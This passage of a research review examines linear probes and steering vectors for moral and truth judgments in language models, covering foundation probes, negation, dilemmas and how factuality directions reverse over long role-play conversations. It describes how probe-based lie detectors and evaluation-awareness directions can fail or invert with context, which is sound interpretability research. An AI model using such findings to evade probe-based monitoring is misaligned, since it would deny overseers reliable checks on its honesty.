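The other study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), tests whether the foundations have anything in common. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate linear probe for each of six foundations on OLMo base models. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic.

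In the main model, OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between the six probes was about 0.26 in the middle layers. The probes would point the same way, with cosines near 1, if the model had only a general detector for moral text, and the cosines would be near 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013, even though each could reach perfect accuracy.

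The study also shows that a poor control can create a common direction. When six non-moral probes used the same 40 neutral sentences for comparison, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. The shared neutral set contributes to every direction, as the shared safe prompts did in Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes. Giving each moral sentence its own neutral counterpart avoids this.

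The contrast between 0.26 and 0.013 is still weaker evidence for a moral component than it looks, because care, fairness and loyalty are related topics, whereas tense, sentiment and formality are not. Six kinds of emotion or six branches of sport might also give a mean cosine well above zero. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and that no control isolated this. The study's causal tests are preliminary and have no random directions for comparison.

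Each probe also had 2,049 parameters but only 32 training pairs, or 64 sentences. Resampling the pairs gave directions whose cosine similarity to the originals was about 0.8 or more in layers 6 to 15, but lower in the early layers.

A comparison with a second dataset is more worrying. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Reblitz-Richardson used difference of means to compute one set of directions from the study's own sentences and another from 30 published moral scenarios. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two datasets, lower than the mean cosine of 0.41 between directions for different foundations within the study's own dataset, though that mean came from a different layer. Directions at wide angles can still have similar effects, as the steering experiments with different prompt styles showed, but these figures make it hard to treat any of them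 as the model's single direction for a foundation such as care.

In Reblitz-Richardson's study, as in Yu and colleagues', the foundations did not form individualizing and binding groups. However, the test had little chance of detecting such groups. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a p-value of 0.10. Both studies found loyalty and authority close together, at least in the layer that Reblitz-Richardson shows in detail. Yu and colleagues usually found sanctity isolated, but Reblitz-Richardson most often found it paired with care.

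### What each contrast leaves behind

At first sight the results conflict, because Liga and colleagues found one direction for all verdicts while the other two studies found several directions for morality. Much of the conflict disappears once we ask which differences each subtraction cancels. Suppose, as a simplification, that the hidden state for a text is

h = t + yv

where t depends on the topic, v is the verdict direction, and y is 1 for good conduct, −1 for bad conduct and 0 for neutral text. Subtracting the worse version of an act from the better one gives (t + v) − (t − v) = 2v. The topic cancels and the verdict remains. Subtracting neutral text from moral text gives

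(t_moral − t_neutral) + ȳv

where ȳ is the average verdict on the moral text. If good and bad acts are equally common, ȳ is zero and only the topic remains. If most of the moral sentences describe wrongdoing, the result also contains some of −v.

| Study | Contrast | What mainly remains |
|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues, verdict direction | Better against worse version of the same phrase | Good or bad |
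| Liga and colleagues, topic direction | Moral against other normative phrases | Which standard applies, with some disapproval |
| Yu and colleagues | One foundation against social conventions | Which kind of norm is at stake, and perhaps how serious the breach is |
| Reblitz-Richardson | One foundation against matched neutral text | Moral content, with any disapproval or emotional charge it carries |

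Only the first of these separates right from wrong. Yu and colleagues describe their directions as marking the presence of a foundation. A model can represent theft and blasphemy as different topics and still represent both as wrong along the same direction, so separate foundation directions are compatible with a shared verdict direction.

The part shared by Reblitz-Richardson's six directions might be the verdict direction, reversed. Suppose each foundation direction is the sum of a foundation-specific part of length a and a shared part of length b, with the specific parts at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between any two directions is then b² / (a² + b²), which equals 0.26 when b is about 0.59 times a. A moderate amount of disapproval in every set of moral sentences would be enough to produce that cosine. The negative cosines between topic and verdict in Liga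 and colleagues' models make this explanation plausible. Comparing the six directions with a verdict direction from the same OLMo model would test it.

The same distinction weakens one of Yu and colleagues' conclusions. They take the separate foundation directions as support for the view that morality has several independent dimensions, and against the view that all of morality is about harm. But these are views about why people condemn an act. A model whose moral verdicts depended only on harm would still need to distinguish a broken promise from a desecrated grave, so it could have separate directions too.

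The steering results are harder to compare, because the foundation directions changed answers about moral priorities, while Liga and colleagues measured verdicts on particular acts. A direction that only marks a topic could easily change answers about priorities without changing which acts a model condemns. Both studies used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, so it would be practical to run the missing experiment, which is to add the care direction to these models and measure their verdicts. If the direction influences judgments of harm, adding it should widen the gap between comforting and mocking a child without changing the gap between greeting and avoiding a host. If it only marks the topic, it should make the models more likely to call both pairs of acts a matter of morality, with little change in either gap.

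## Whether directions combine: negation, conjunction and moral dilemmas

Researchers find most truth and verdict directions using simple sentences, which make one claim or describe one act with one morally relevant feature. If these directions combine, adding "not" should move a statement to the opposite end of the truth direction, and two statements joined with "and" or "or" should fall at the end that matches their combined truth value. When two values conflict, as when a nurse breaks protocol to spare a dying patient pain, we should be able to build the direction for the dilemma from the directions for the two values alone.

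### What a sum of directions can express

A model could place a compound sentence along its truth direction by adding the scores of its two parts, where a true statement scores 1 and a false one scores −1.

| First part | Second part | Sum | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | True | True |
| True | False | 0 | False | True |
| False | True | 0 | False | True |
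| False | False | −2 | False | False |

A threshold on the sum separates true sentences from false ones if it lies between 0 and 2 for "and", or between −2 and 0 for "or". The AUROC is therefore 1 for each word, even though the sum doesn't depend on which word joins the parts, so a high AUROC on conjunctions alone is no evidence that the model has applied "and". A better test mixes "and" sentences with "or" sentences. If all eight cases in the table are equally common, the sum has an AUROC of 0.875, and no single threshold classifies more than six of the eight correctly. The model could separate all eight by adding a constant for the joining word, −1 for "and" and 1 for "or", which makes every true sentence positive and every false one negative.

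If true is coded as +1 and false as −1, a sentence's truth value is that of its core claim, multiplied by −1 if the sentence contains "not". Adding a constant can't produce this change of sign. As with honesty, a weighted sum can't compute the product, so computing it requires a nonlinear step.

Moral considerations raise the same problems. If theft counts −3 and saving a life counts 5, the sum favors stealing medicine for a dying child. A sum works well here because one consideration outweighs the other. Permission, however, cancels a wrong. Suppose borrowing a bicycle without permission scores −3, and borrowing it with permission scores 0. A sum gives these values only if permission is worth 3, but then someone who has permission and leaves the bicycle alone also scores 3, as if for a good deed. A threshold at −1.5 would still separate borrowing without permission from the acceptable cases,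 so a test that uses only the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would miss the error.

Other considerations reverse a verdict. Helping a rescuer is good and helping a burglar is bad, but the verdicts switch for hindering. This pattern has the same form as negation. Adding a score for the action to a score for the other person's aim cannot give the right verdict in all four cases.

### Truth directions under logical operators

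*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about one of six topics, such as animal classes or city locations, and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. It counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
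| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

They compared logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, the difference of means and a small nonlinear network. The choice of probe made little difference for Llama-2-13B-Chat and larger models. They attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes.

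They trained on all the simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe transferred to both, though scores were lower for "or" than for "and" on three topics. Because they tested the two words separately, a plain sum of the parts could have produced these successes.

An AUROC just above 0.5 is also a weak standard. At 0.55, the probe still ranks the false statement above the true one in 45% of pairs. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and report that probes trained and tested on statements about animals still scored between 0.50 and 0.58. Two of the four scores would have met this standard.

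A probe with no information about truth does not always score 0.5, either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers only on the wording of statements and tests them on Marks and Tegmark's datasets. A classifier trained on statements about cities scores 0.35 on the negated versions. One trained on "larger than" scores 0.00 on "smaller than", because a statement with the same two numbers in the same order now has the opposite truth value. On that transfer, Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.07 in the 13B model, almost as low as the wording classifier, and 0.55 in the 70B model, far above the wording classifier but barely above 0.5. Their transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary scored 0.97, well above the wording classifier's 0.49.

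#### Why a probe can be perfectly wrong

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) applied probes trained on statements about cities to negated versions of those statements. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was near 0, which means the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well.

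They explain the change with two directions, following earlier work by Bürger and colleagues. Let g be a general truth direction and p a polarity direction, which reverses in sentences with "not". In simplified form, with y = 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, the hidden states are

affirmative: y(g + p)

negated: y(g − p)

A probe trained on affirmative sentences points along g + p, so a negated sentence scores

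y(g − p)·(g + p) = y(‖g‖² − ‖p‖²)

The probe transfers if g is longer than p and gives reversed answers if p is longer. At layer 7, g accounted for about 10% of the variation related to truth and p for about 38%, which fits the reversed scores. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In deeper layers, where the model has already done the nonlinear computation that negation requires, g accounted for more than p.

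Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 for the base version of this model and layer 13 for the instruction-tuned one, both close to the crossover. Their probes' failures on two topics may therefore be due to the choice of layer as much as to any inconsistency in the model.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes for single facts about cities also worked on two facts joined by "and", but probes generalized less well to statements that involved counting. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57. A probe trained on five cities scored 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction. Probes for sums with one arithmetic operation also did worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, which may have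 contributed. An act with five considerations for and against it may be more like the list of five cities than like two facts joined by "and".

A model may fail to use the truth of a negated statement even when a probe can decode it from the hidden states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes recovered the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in both versions of every model, but several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. Swapping hidden states between versions showed that, from the middle layers on, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement, where the model converts its representation of the statement into an answer.

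### "Should" and "should not"

A model's moral verdict on an action should also stay the same when the question is negated. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that somebody should, or should not, perform an action. The study counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the action 24% of the time under the affirmative wording and 77% under the negated one.

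In their raw answers, these models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. A model that consistently opposed an action would reject "should" and accept "should not", but adding "not" hardly changed how often these models agreed. They may have ignored the "not", or they may tend to disagree with any proposal. Most commercial models were more stable.

The standard is not quite exact, because someone who thinks the action is permissible but not required can coherently reject both statements. Only one of the 198 responses coded by hand took that view. The hand coding also showed that the agree-or-disagree measure overcounts endorsements by 38%, so the true swing is smaller.

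This experiment measured answers, not hidden states. The nearest evidence about directions comes from Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes worked on both "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong", so the truth direction in Llama-3.3-70B still tracks truth when a verdict is negated. It appears that no one has tested whether a verdict direction, which responds to the act itself, reverses when the act is negated.

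### Dilemmas between moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the six single-foundation directions combine in moral conflicts. The six foundations form 15 pairs, and a language model wrote 20 short scenarios for each pair, such as a nurse's conflict between care and authority. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to separate the scenarios from matched neutral sentences.

Let w_A and w_B be the directions for two foundations and w_AB the direction for dilemmas between them, scaled to length 1. The score is the share of w_AB's squared length that lies in the plane of the other two:

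S = ‖projection of w_AB onto the plane of w_A and w_B‖²

If w_A = (1, 0, 0), w_B = (0, 1, 0) and w_AB = (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), the projection is (0.36, 0.48, 0) and S = 0.36. S would be 1 if the dilemma's direction were exactly a weighted sum of its foundations' directions.

A random direction would score about 0.001 in this model, but that baseline is too easy to beat because all the moral directions have something in common. The fairer comparison uses the planes of foundation pairs in which neither foundation is part of the dilemma.

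| Model | Score for the dilemma's own foundations | Score for unrelated foundations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.118 | 0.044 | 2.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.090 | 0.032 | 2.8 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.118 | 0.045 | 2.6 |

The scores in the table are inflated because they come from the best layer for each dilemma. Averaged over all layers of the 1B model, the own-foundation score was 0.091, or 2.3 times the comparison score of 0.039. It was higher at every layer, so the dilemma directions do share something with the directions of their foundations. But even the own-foundation score in the table leaves 88% of the squared length unexplained, which means the dilemma direction is about 70 degrees from the plane. Adding the other four foundations raised the all-layer average only from 0.091 to 0.109.

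The dilemma directions were also more similar when they shared a foundation. At layer 13, the mean cosine was 0.273 for pairs that shared one and 0.196 for pairs that didn't. Both values would be much higher if each dilemma direction were the exact sum of its two foundation directions. The foundation directions had a mean cosine c of about 0.23 at that layer, so the expected cosine would be (1 + 3c) / (2 + 2c) = 0.69 for pairs that share a foundation (A + B and A + C) and 4c / (2 + 2c) = 0.37 for pairs that don't (A + B and C + D).

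#### Conflict or noise?

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the remainder largely to features specific to conflict, such as tension and the framing of a trade-off. The main alternative explanation is estimation noise, because each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs, half as many as each single-foundation probe.

The study checked for noise by resampling the training pairs with replacement and retraining. It called a direction stable if the new versions had an average cosine above 0.7 with the original, and 239 of 240 directions passed. This threshold is too low to be informative. Suppose that the 16 difference vectors were pure noise, equally long and at right angles to one another. A resample repeats some of them and omits others, and the cosine between its average and the original average is about

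1 / √(2 − 1/16) = 0.72

Trained probes are not simple averages, but the calculation suggests that directions with no signal at all could pass.

The dilemma directions contain some signal, since they align more closely with their own foundations than with others, but they also contain an unknown amount of noise. If every measured direction had a cosine of 0.7 with the one that unlimited data would give, a dilemma that lay exactly in the plane of its foundations would score roughly 0.7² × 0.7² = 0.24 instead of 1. Noise of that size would explain most of the gap between 1 and the observed 0.118, but the observed score would still be only half of what exact composition predicts.

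The part of the remainder that noise does not explain may have a cause other than conflict. The foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are short stories, and Reblitz-Richardson gives this difference in style as a likely reason the two sets of directions form separate clusters. A useful control would be stories in which both foundations favor the same act, such as a nurse who relieves pain by following protocol. If those stories left the same remainder, conflict could not explain it. Estimating each dilemma direction separately from two halves of the scenarios would measure the noise directly.

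The two foundations contributed almost equally to the part of each dilemma inside the plane (0.486 on average, where 0.5 is an even split). The paper concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". This goes beyond the evidence, because all these probes contrast moral with neutral text and so find topic directions. Equal contributions mean only that both topics are present. The part of the dilemma outside the plane could still contain a verdict on the nurse.

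### Adding steering vectors for values

Researchers can also test composition by adding two steering vectors at once and checking whether both effects appear. The effects may interfere if the vectors are not orthogonal. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each. *ORBIT* (2026) reports cosines from −0.45, for concise and expert tones, to 0.46, for casual and empathetic ones. Adding these pairs would change each effect to 0.55 and 1.46 times its intended size, respectively.

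Experiments that combine steering vectors have had mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues mostly failed in 2024 when they summed vectors for several abstract safety concepts, because the behaviors interfered with one another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers all 171 pairs of 19 character traits in one model, at the highest steering strength used. The traits combined constructively in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and the vectors interfered destructively in 40. Dominance also occurs outside work on vectors. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) measured only the text that models produced when steered towards several values at set strengths, and found that a strong value tends to dominate.

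For ethical theories, the difficulty starts with the single vectors. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector is the difference between hidden states under an instruction to apply the theory and under a neutral instruction. Any two such vectors can be written as

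v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

where s is the part they have in common and d the part that distinguishes them. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, d made up only 5 to 8% of the squared length, so the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90. The common part was mostly a request to apply some ethical framework, whichever it was.

The outputs matched the geometry of the vectors. An AI evaluator scored each response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Instructions in the prompt raised the requested theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors each changed both scores similarly, and in some cases they produced the same response word for word. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, were less similar to each other and did make the responses diverge.

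Adding the two vectors to represent a conflict between the theories, which Xu and Sun did not do, would give v_K + v_U = 2s. Everything specific to either theory would cancel, leaving only a stronger request for ethical reasoning.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a common remedy for overlap, which is to subtract from the second vector its component along the first before adding them. With vectors of length 1, the result is

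v₁ + (v₂ − c v₁) = (1 − c)v₁ + v₂

At a cosine of 0.875, the subtraction leaves only an eighth of the first vector. If v₁ is Kantian and v₂ utilitarian, the combined vector is nearly the utilitarian vector alone. The subtraction works for traits that overlap slightly, but not for values whose directions mostly overlap.

### Chained factual relations

Facts offer a clearer case of composition, because one relation can follow another. A landmark has a country, and the country has a capital. If the affine maps for two relations are W₁s + b₁ and W₂s + b₂, applying one after the other gives

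W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again affine. On paper, then, two linear relations always make a third. But the maps of Hernandez and colleagues start in a middle layer and end after the final one, so the output of the first map is not a suitable input for the second. To chain the relations without writing anything down, a model has to find the country early enough for the remaining layers to look up its capital.

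Models often fail to chain two facts even when they get each one right separately. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested 18 chained tasks. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every separate step right, it still got the chain wrong in 20 to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 to 39% in the largest. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which can write out intermediate steps, failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

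The small Llama used one of two routes when it succeeded. When asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, it first represented the English opposite, which Khandelwal and Pavlick could read from its middle layers. When asked for the birth year of a film's director, it usually gave the year without any readable trace of the director. This direct route was more common in tasks where adding one fixed offset to the question's vector came close to the final answer's vector (r² = 0.65).

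A good linear fit from start to finish may therefore indicate that the model has skipped the intermediate step. Similarly, a model could go straight from an act, such as "taking someone's bicycle", to the verdict "wrong" without representing the owner's loss or lack of consent. An affine map would fit such verdicts well on familiar acts but would be most likely to fail when the owner has given permission.

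## Whether a direction keeps its meaning during a conversation

Most of the experiments so far measured directions in short prompts containing a single statement, request or act. A lie detector for a chat model would also have to work after an hour of conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction for factual answers can reverse within a few messages, so that false answers score higher on it than true ones.

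### Fitting the directions

Lampinen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had already answered, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. This gave them a state for both the factual and the non-factual answer, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. "Yes" is right for half the questions, so a probe can't identify factual answers just by detecting that word.

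They trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions in an empty context, meaning with no earlier messages. Questions about ethics gave an ethics direction in the same way. Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual (or ethical) answer and a⁻ the other one. The margin score is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

summed over the questions. A question whose answers score 3 and −2 adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin doesn't mean that every question has reversed, since one question at −5 outweighs two at 1.

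Any change that affects both answers equally, such as adding the same vector to both hidden states, leaves the margin the same. The margin can reverse only if the conversation changes how the two answers differ.

### Opposite day

The main model was Gemma 3 27B, a chat model. In the first message, the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two more exchanges give examples, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

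The announcement alone greatly reduced the factuality margin on held-out questions, and the examples made it negative. The ethics margin reversed too. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise. Gemma's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%.

The obvious explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the context calls for. In an empty context that is the true answer, so the training data could not separate the two. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state represents truth and the second represents whether the answer is the expected one:

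| Context | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Margin along (1, 2) | Margin along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 10 | 2 |
| Opposite day | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | −6 | 2 |

A difference of means computed from the empty context points along (1, 2) and reverses on opposite day. Computing it from both contexts together gives (1, 0), which doesn't reverse. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and used the resulting, more robust factuality direction in their later experiments. They didn't do this for ethics, so the evidence about moral answers comes only from the simpler direction and this one game.

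### Longer conversations

The robust direction also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written them, although it had not. One, from earlier published work, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly.

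| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The factuality margin also stayed positive for general questions and became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The chakras result is easier to interpret than results for questions like "Do you experience qualia?", whose "factual" answer is disputed.

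The probe's stability on general questions is partly due to selection. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe classified general questions best, and they counted its performance after these same conversations when choosing. The reversal does not depend on which layer they chose, since it appeared at every layer from the one where factuality became readable (around layer 24 to 26) onward.

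Several variations help to identify the cause:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin switched back and forth with the side the model was playing.
- A science fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun, which the model supplied at the user's request, changed the margin very little. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.
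- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The small model may simply be worse at following a long conversation.

Another method, contrast-consistent search, finds a direction without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that classified general questions well in a short prompt. After a conversation, many of these 70 directions did worse than chance even on general questions.

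#### Steering after a conversation

Steering at the answer token can't test whether a direction affects the answer, because the model has already answered. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". In an empty context, adding this direction made Gemma say "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma say "No" more often to questions about chakras. For the questions about consciousness, steering had much the same effect before and after the conversation.

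An intervention can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect in a new context. This result doesn't establish that the model uses the factuality direction from the main experiments, which was measured at a different token.

### Role, belief or correlate

Lampinen and colleagues favor the view that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. The argument between two copies supports this view, since a model's beliefs about consciousness are unlikely to change with every message. Role-play is also a plausible cause of such changes in ordinary use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models along the main axis that separates one role from another. They drifted away from the usual assistant role most often in long conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

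Another possibility is that the conversation changes what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that prompts can do this, so a belief measured in one context may not persist in another. Whether a conversation changes beliefs depends largely on how belief change is defined. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts any change in stated belief or behavior after more context as a belief shift. By that standard, the chakras conversation changed Gemma's beliefs, but so did opposite day, which is only a game.

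Some sensitivity to context is also correct. "The children are wet" should become more probable after "Four children are playing in some water." Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured such effects with several truth probes in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. For one probe on Llama-2-7B, the average probability of a correct answer to a science question rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when supporting premises came first. In Llama-2-13B, moving the hidden states of the premises towards "false" lowered the probability of the conclusions by up to about ten percentage points, so the position of one statement along a truth direction affects the position of later ones. In the chakras conversation, the assistant's earlier claims could serve as premises.

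However, random characters in place of the premises changed that Llama-2-7B probe's output about as much as the real premises did, which would not happen if the output reflected rational belief revision. Training the probes on examples that included premises reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The probe's score may also depend on something that only correlates with truth in its training data. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe on models' first answers to factual questions, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, as a truth probe's should. But on 79 of 80 distinct questions, it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. Tran concludes that the score tracks persistence rather than truth. The pattern did not hold up on held-out questions in four other models.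 If Gemma's probe behaved this way, it would give higher scores to claims about chakras because the assistant keeps making them.

The robust direction does not track the answer expected on opposite day, but it could still track what the speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day says that the Earth is larger than the Sun without believing it, whereas the character in the chakras conversation appears to mean what it says. A direction for "what this speaker believes" would therefore fit the opposite-day training and still reverse in the chakras conversation.

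von Klinski and colleagues tested a version of this idea with prompts about a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not express it. On Llama-3.3-70B, all the earlier probes preferred the true answer to the character's belief, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 1.00, except for one whose direction its developers had deliberately inverted. The perfect scores count against the speaker's point of view as a general explanation, although one sentence about a character is a much weaker cue than a long conversation in that character's voice.

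Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe poses a more direct challenge. Its training data included orders to answer wrongly, much like opposite day. It never scored below 0.900 on answers given in character, even in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose robust direction reversed. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the training statements, the token at which the probe reads the answer, and von Klinski and colleagues' use of single questions rather than long conversations. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would show whether Gemma has a truth direction that keeps its sign there.

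#### Observations that would separate the readings

| Test | The direction follows the role | The model's belief has changed | The direction follows another correlate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the role without new evidence | Margin recovers | Margin stays negative | Depends on whether the correlate changes |
| Ask for a decision outside the role that depends on the claim | Model ignores the claim | Model relies on the claim | No clear prediction |
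| Keep the role but remove the suspected correlate | Margin stays negative | Margin stays negative | Margin recovers |

Lampinen and colleagues came close to running the first test. At the end of the chakras conversation, they added a message telling the model it was under evaluation and a reply in which the model criticized its earlier answers. The margin rose substantially but stayed below zero. The reply also called the earlier claims misleading, so it introduced new assertions as well as a new role.

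Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide a method for the second test. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they had models play historical figures and measured how far truth-probe scores moved on claims that were accepted at the time but are false, such as that light travels through an ether. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. They also challenged the model after it made a claim and asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. They compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The results are for Llama-3.3-70B.

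| Training | Probe movement towards "true" | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods, and its probe result covers only those about historical evils, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a model trained on a character's answers often withdrew a claim while staying in character, as expected if it were playing a role rather than expressing a belief. When a system prompt assigned the character, the probe scores of these claims also stayed close to those of other falsehoods. This fits poorly with the reversal in Gemma, but a system prompt lacks the many earlier messages in which the model has already taken a position. Asking Gemma for practical health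 advice after the chakras conversation would apply the same test to that case.

The third test needs a rule that favors the out-of-character answer for a reason unrelated to truth. For example, the user could demand answers in square brackets, and the experimenter could compare "[No]" with "(Yes)". If the margin recovered, the direction would have been tracking obedience, as several earlier lie detectors did.

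### Comparison with factual maps

Factual maps also depend on context. Hernandez and colleagues built a map from athletes to their sports, and it failed in later layers only when the prompt stated the relation. That failure is easier to notice than a reversed direction because the map no longer reproduces the model's answers. In the chakras conversation, the direction still separates the two answers but puts them in the wrong order.

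The maps were also less affected by false context. They often recovered the true answer after a prompt had repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. This may be because the map reads the subject's name, where the model collects stored facts, while the factuality probe reads an answer that the model has processed as its own. Another possible reason is that a repeated sentence changes the context much less than a long role-play does. Applying a factual map to names late in a long role-play would distinguish between these explanations.

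### Consistent across topics but not across contexts

In an empty context, Gemma's factuality direction worked for both general facts and chakras, so it passed the test of content independence. After the chakras conversation, it still worked for general facts but reversed for chakras. The sign depends on the topic and the conversation together, so testing more topics in short prompts would not have revealed the reversal.

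Much smaller changes of context can also alter a direction. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on bare statements and on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles, and at some layers the probes trained on bare statements did much worse on statements that followed the question. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, placed identical tasks in different wordings to build directions for whether a model is being evaluated. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same wording and different tasks.

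Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that sparse autoencoders also assume a stability over time that language models' representations lack. No published experiment appears to have tracked a moral verdict direction through a long conversation. Such an experiment would need to include questions about the acts under discussion, because a check on unrelated questions can miss the reversal entirely. After the chakras conversation, Gemma still answered 95% of general questions correctly.

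## Judgments with more than one valid answer

Telling a friend that her first novel is bad is honest and unkind, and at her book launch it is also rude. Each of these verdicts also applies to many other acts, so the relation between acts and verdicts is many-to-many. This rules out a linear account if the map has to produce a different vector for each verdict, because a map gives only one output per input. The same objection doesn't apply if the map scores the possible verdicts, since several can score high at once.

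### What a fixed offset forces

The problem is familiar from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, which learns a vector for every entity and relation so that, in true triples, the subject and relation vectors add up to approximately the object vector (s + r ≈ o). Training makes the distance ‖s + r − o‖ smaller for true triples than for false ones, which the method creates by replacing the subject or object with a random entity.

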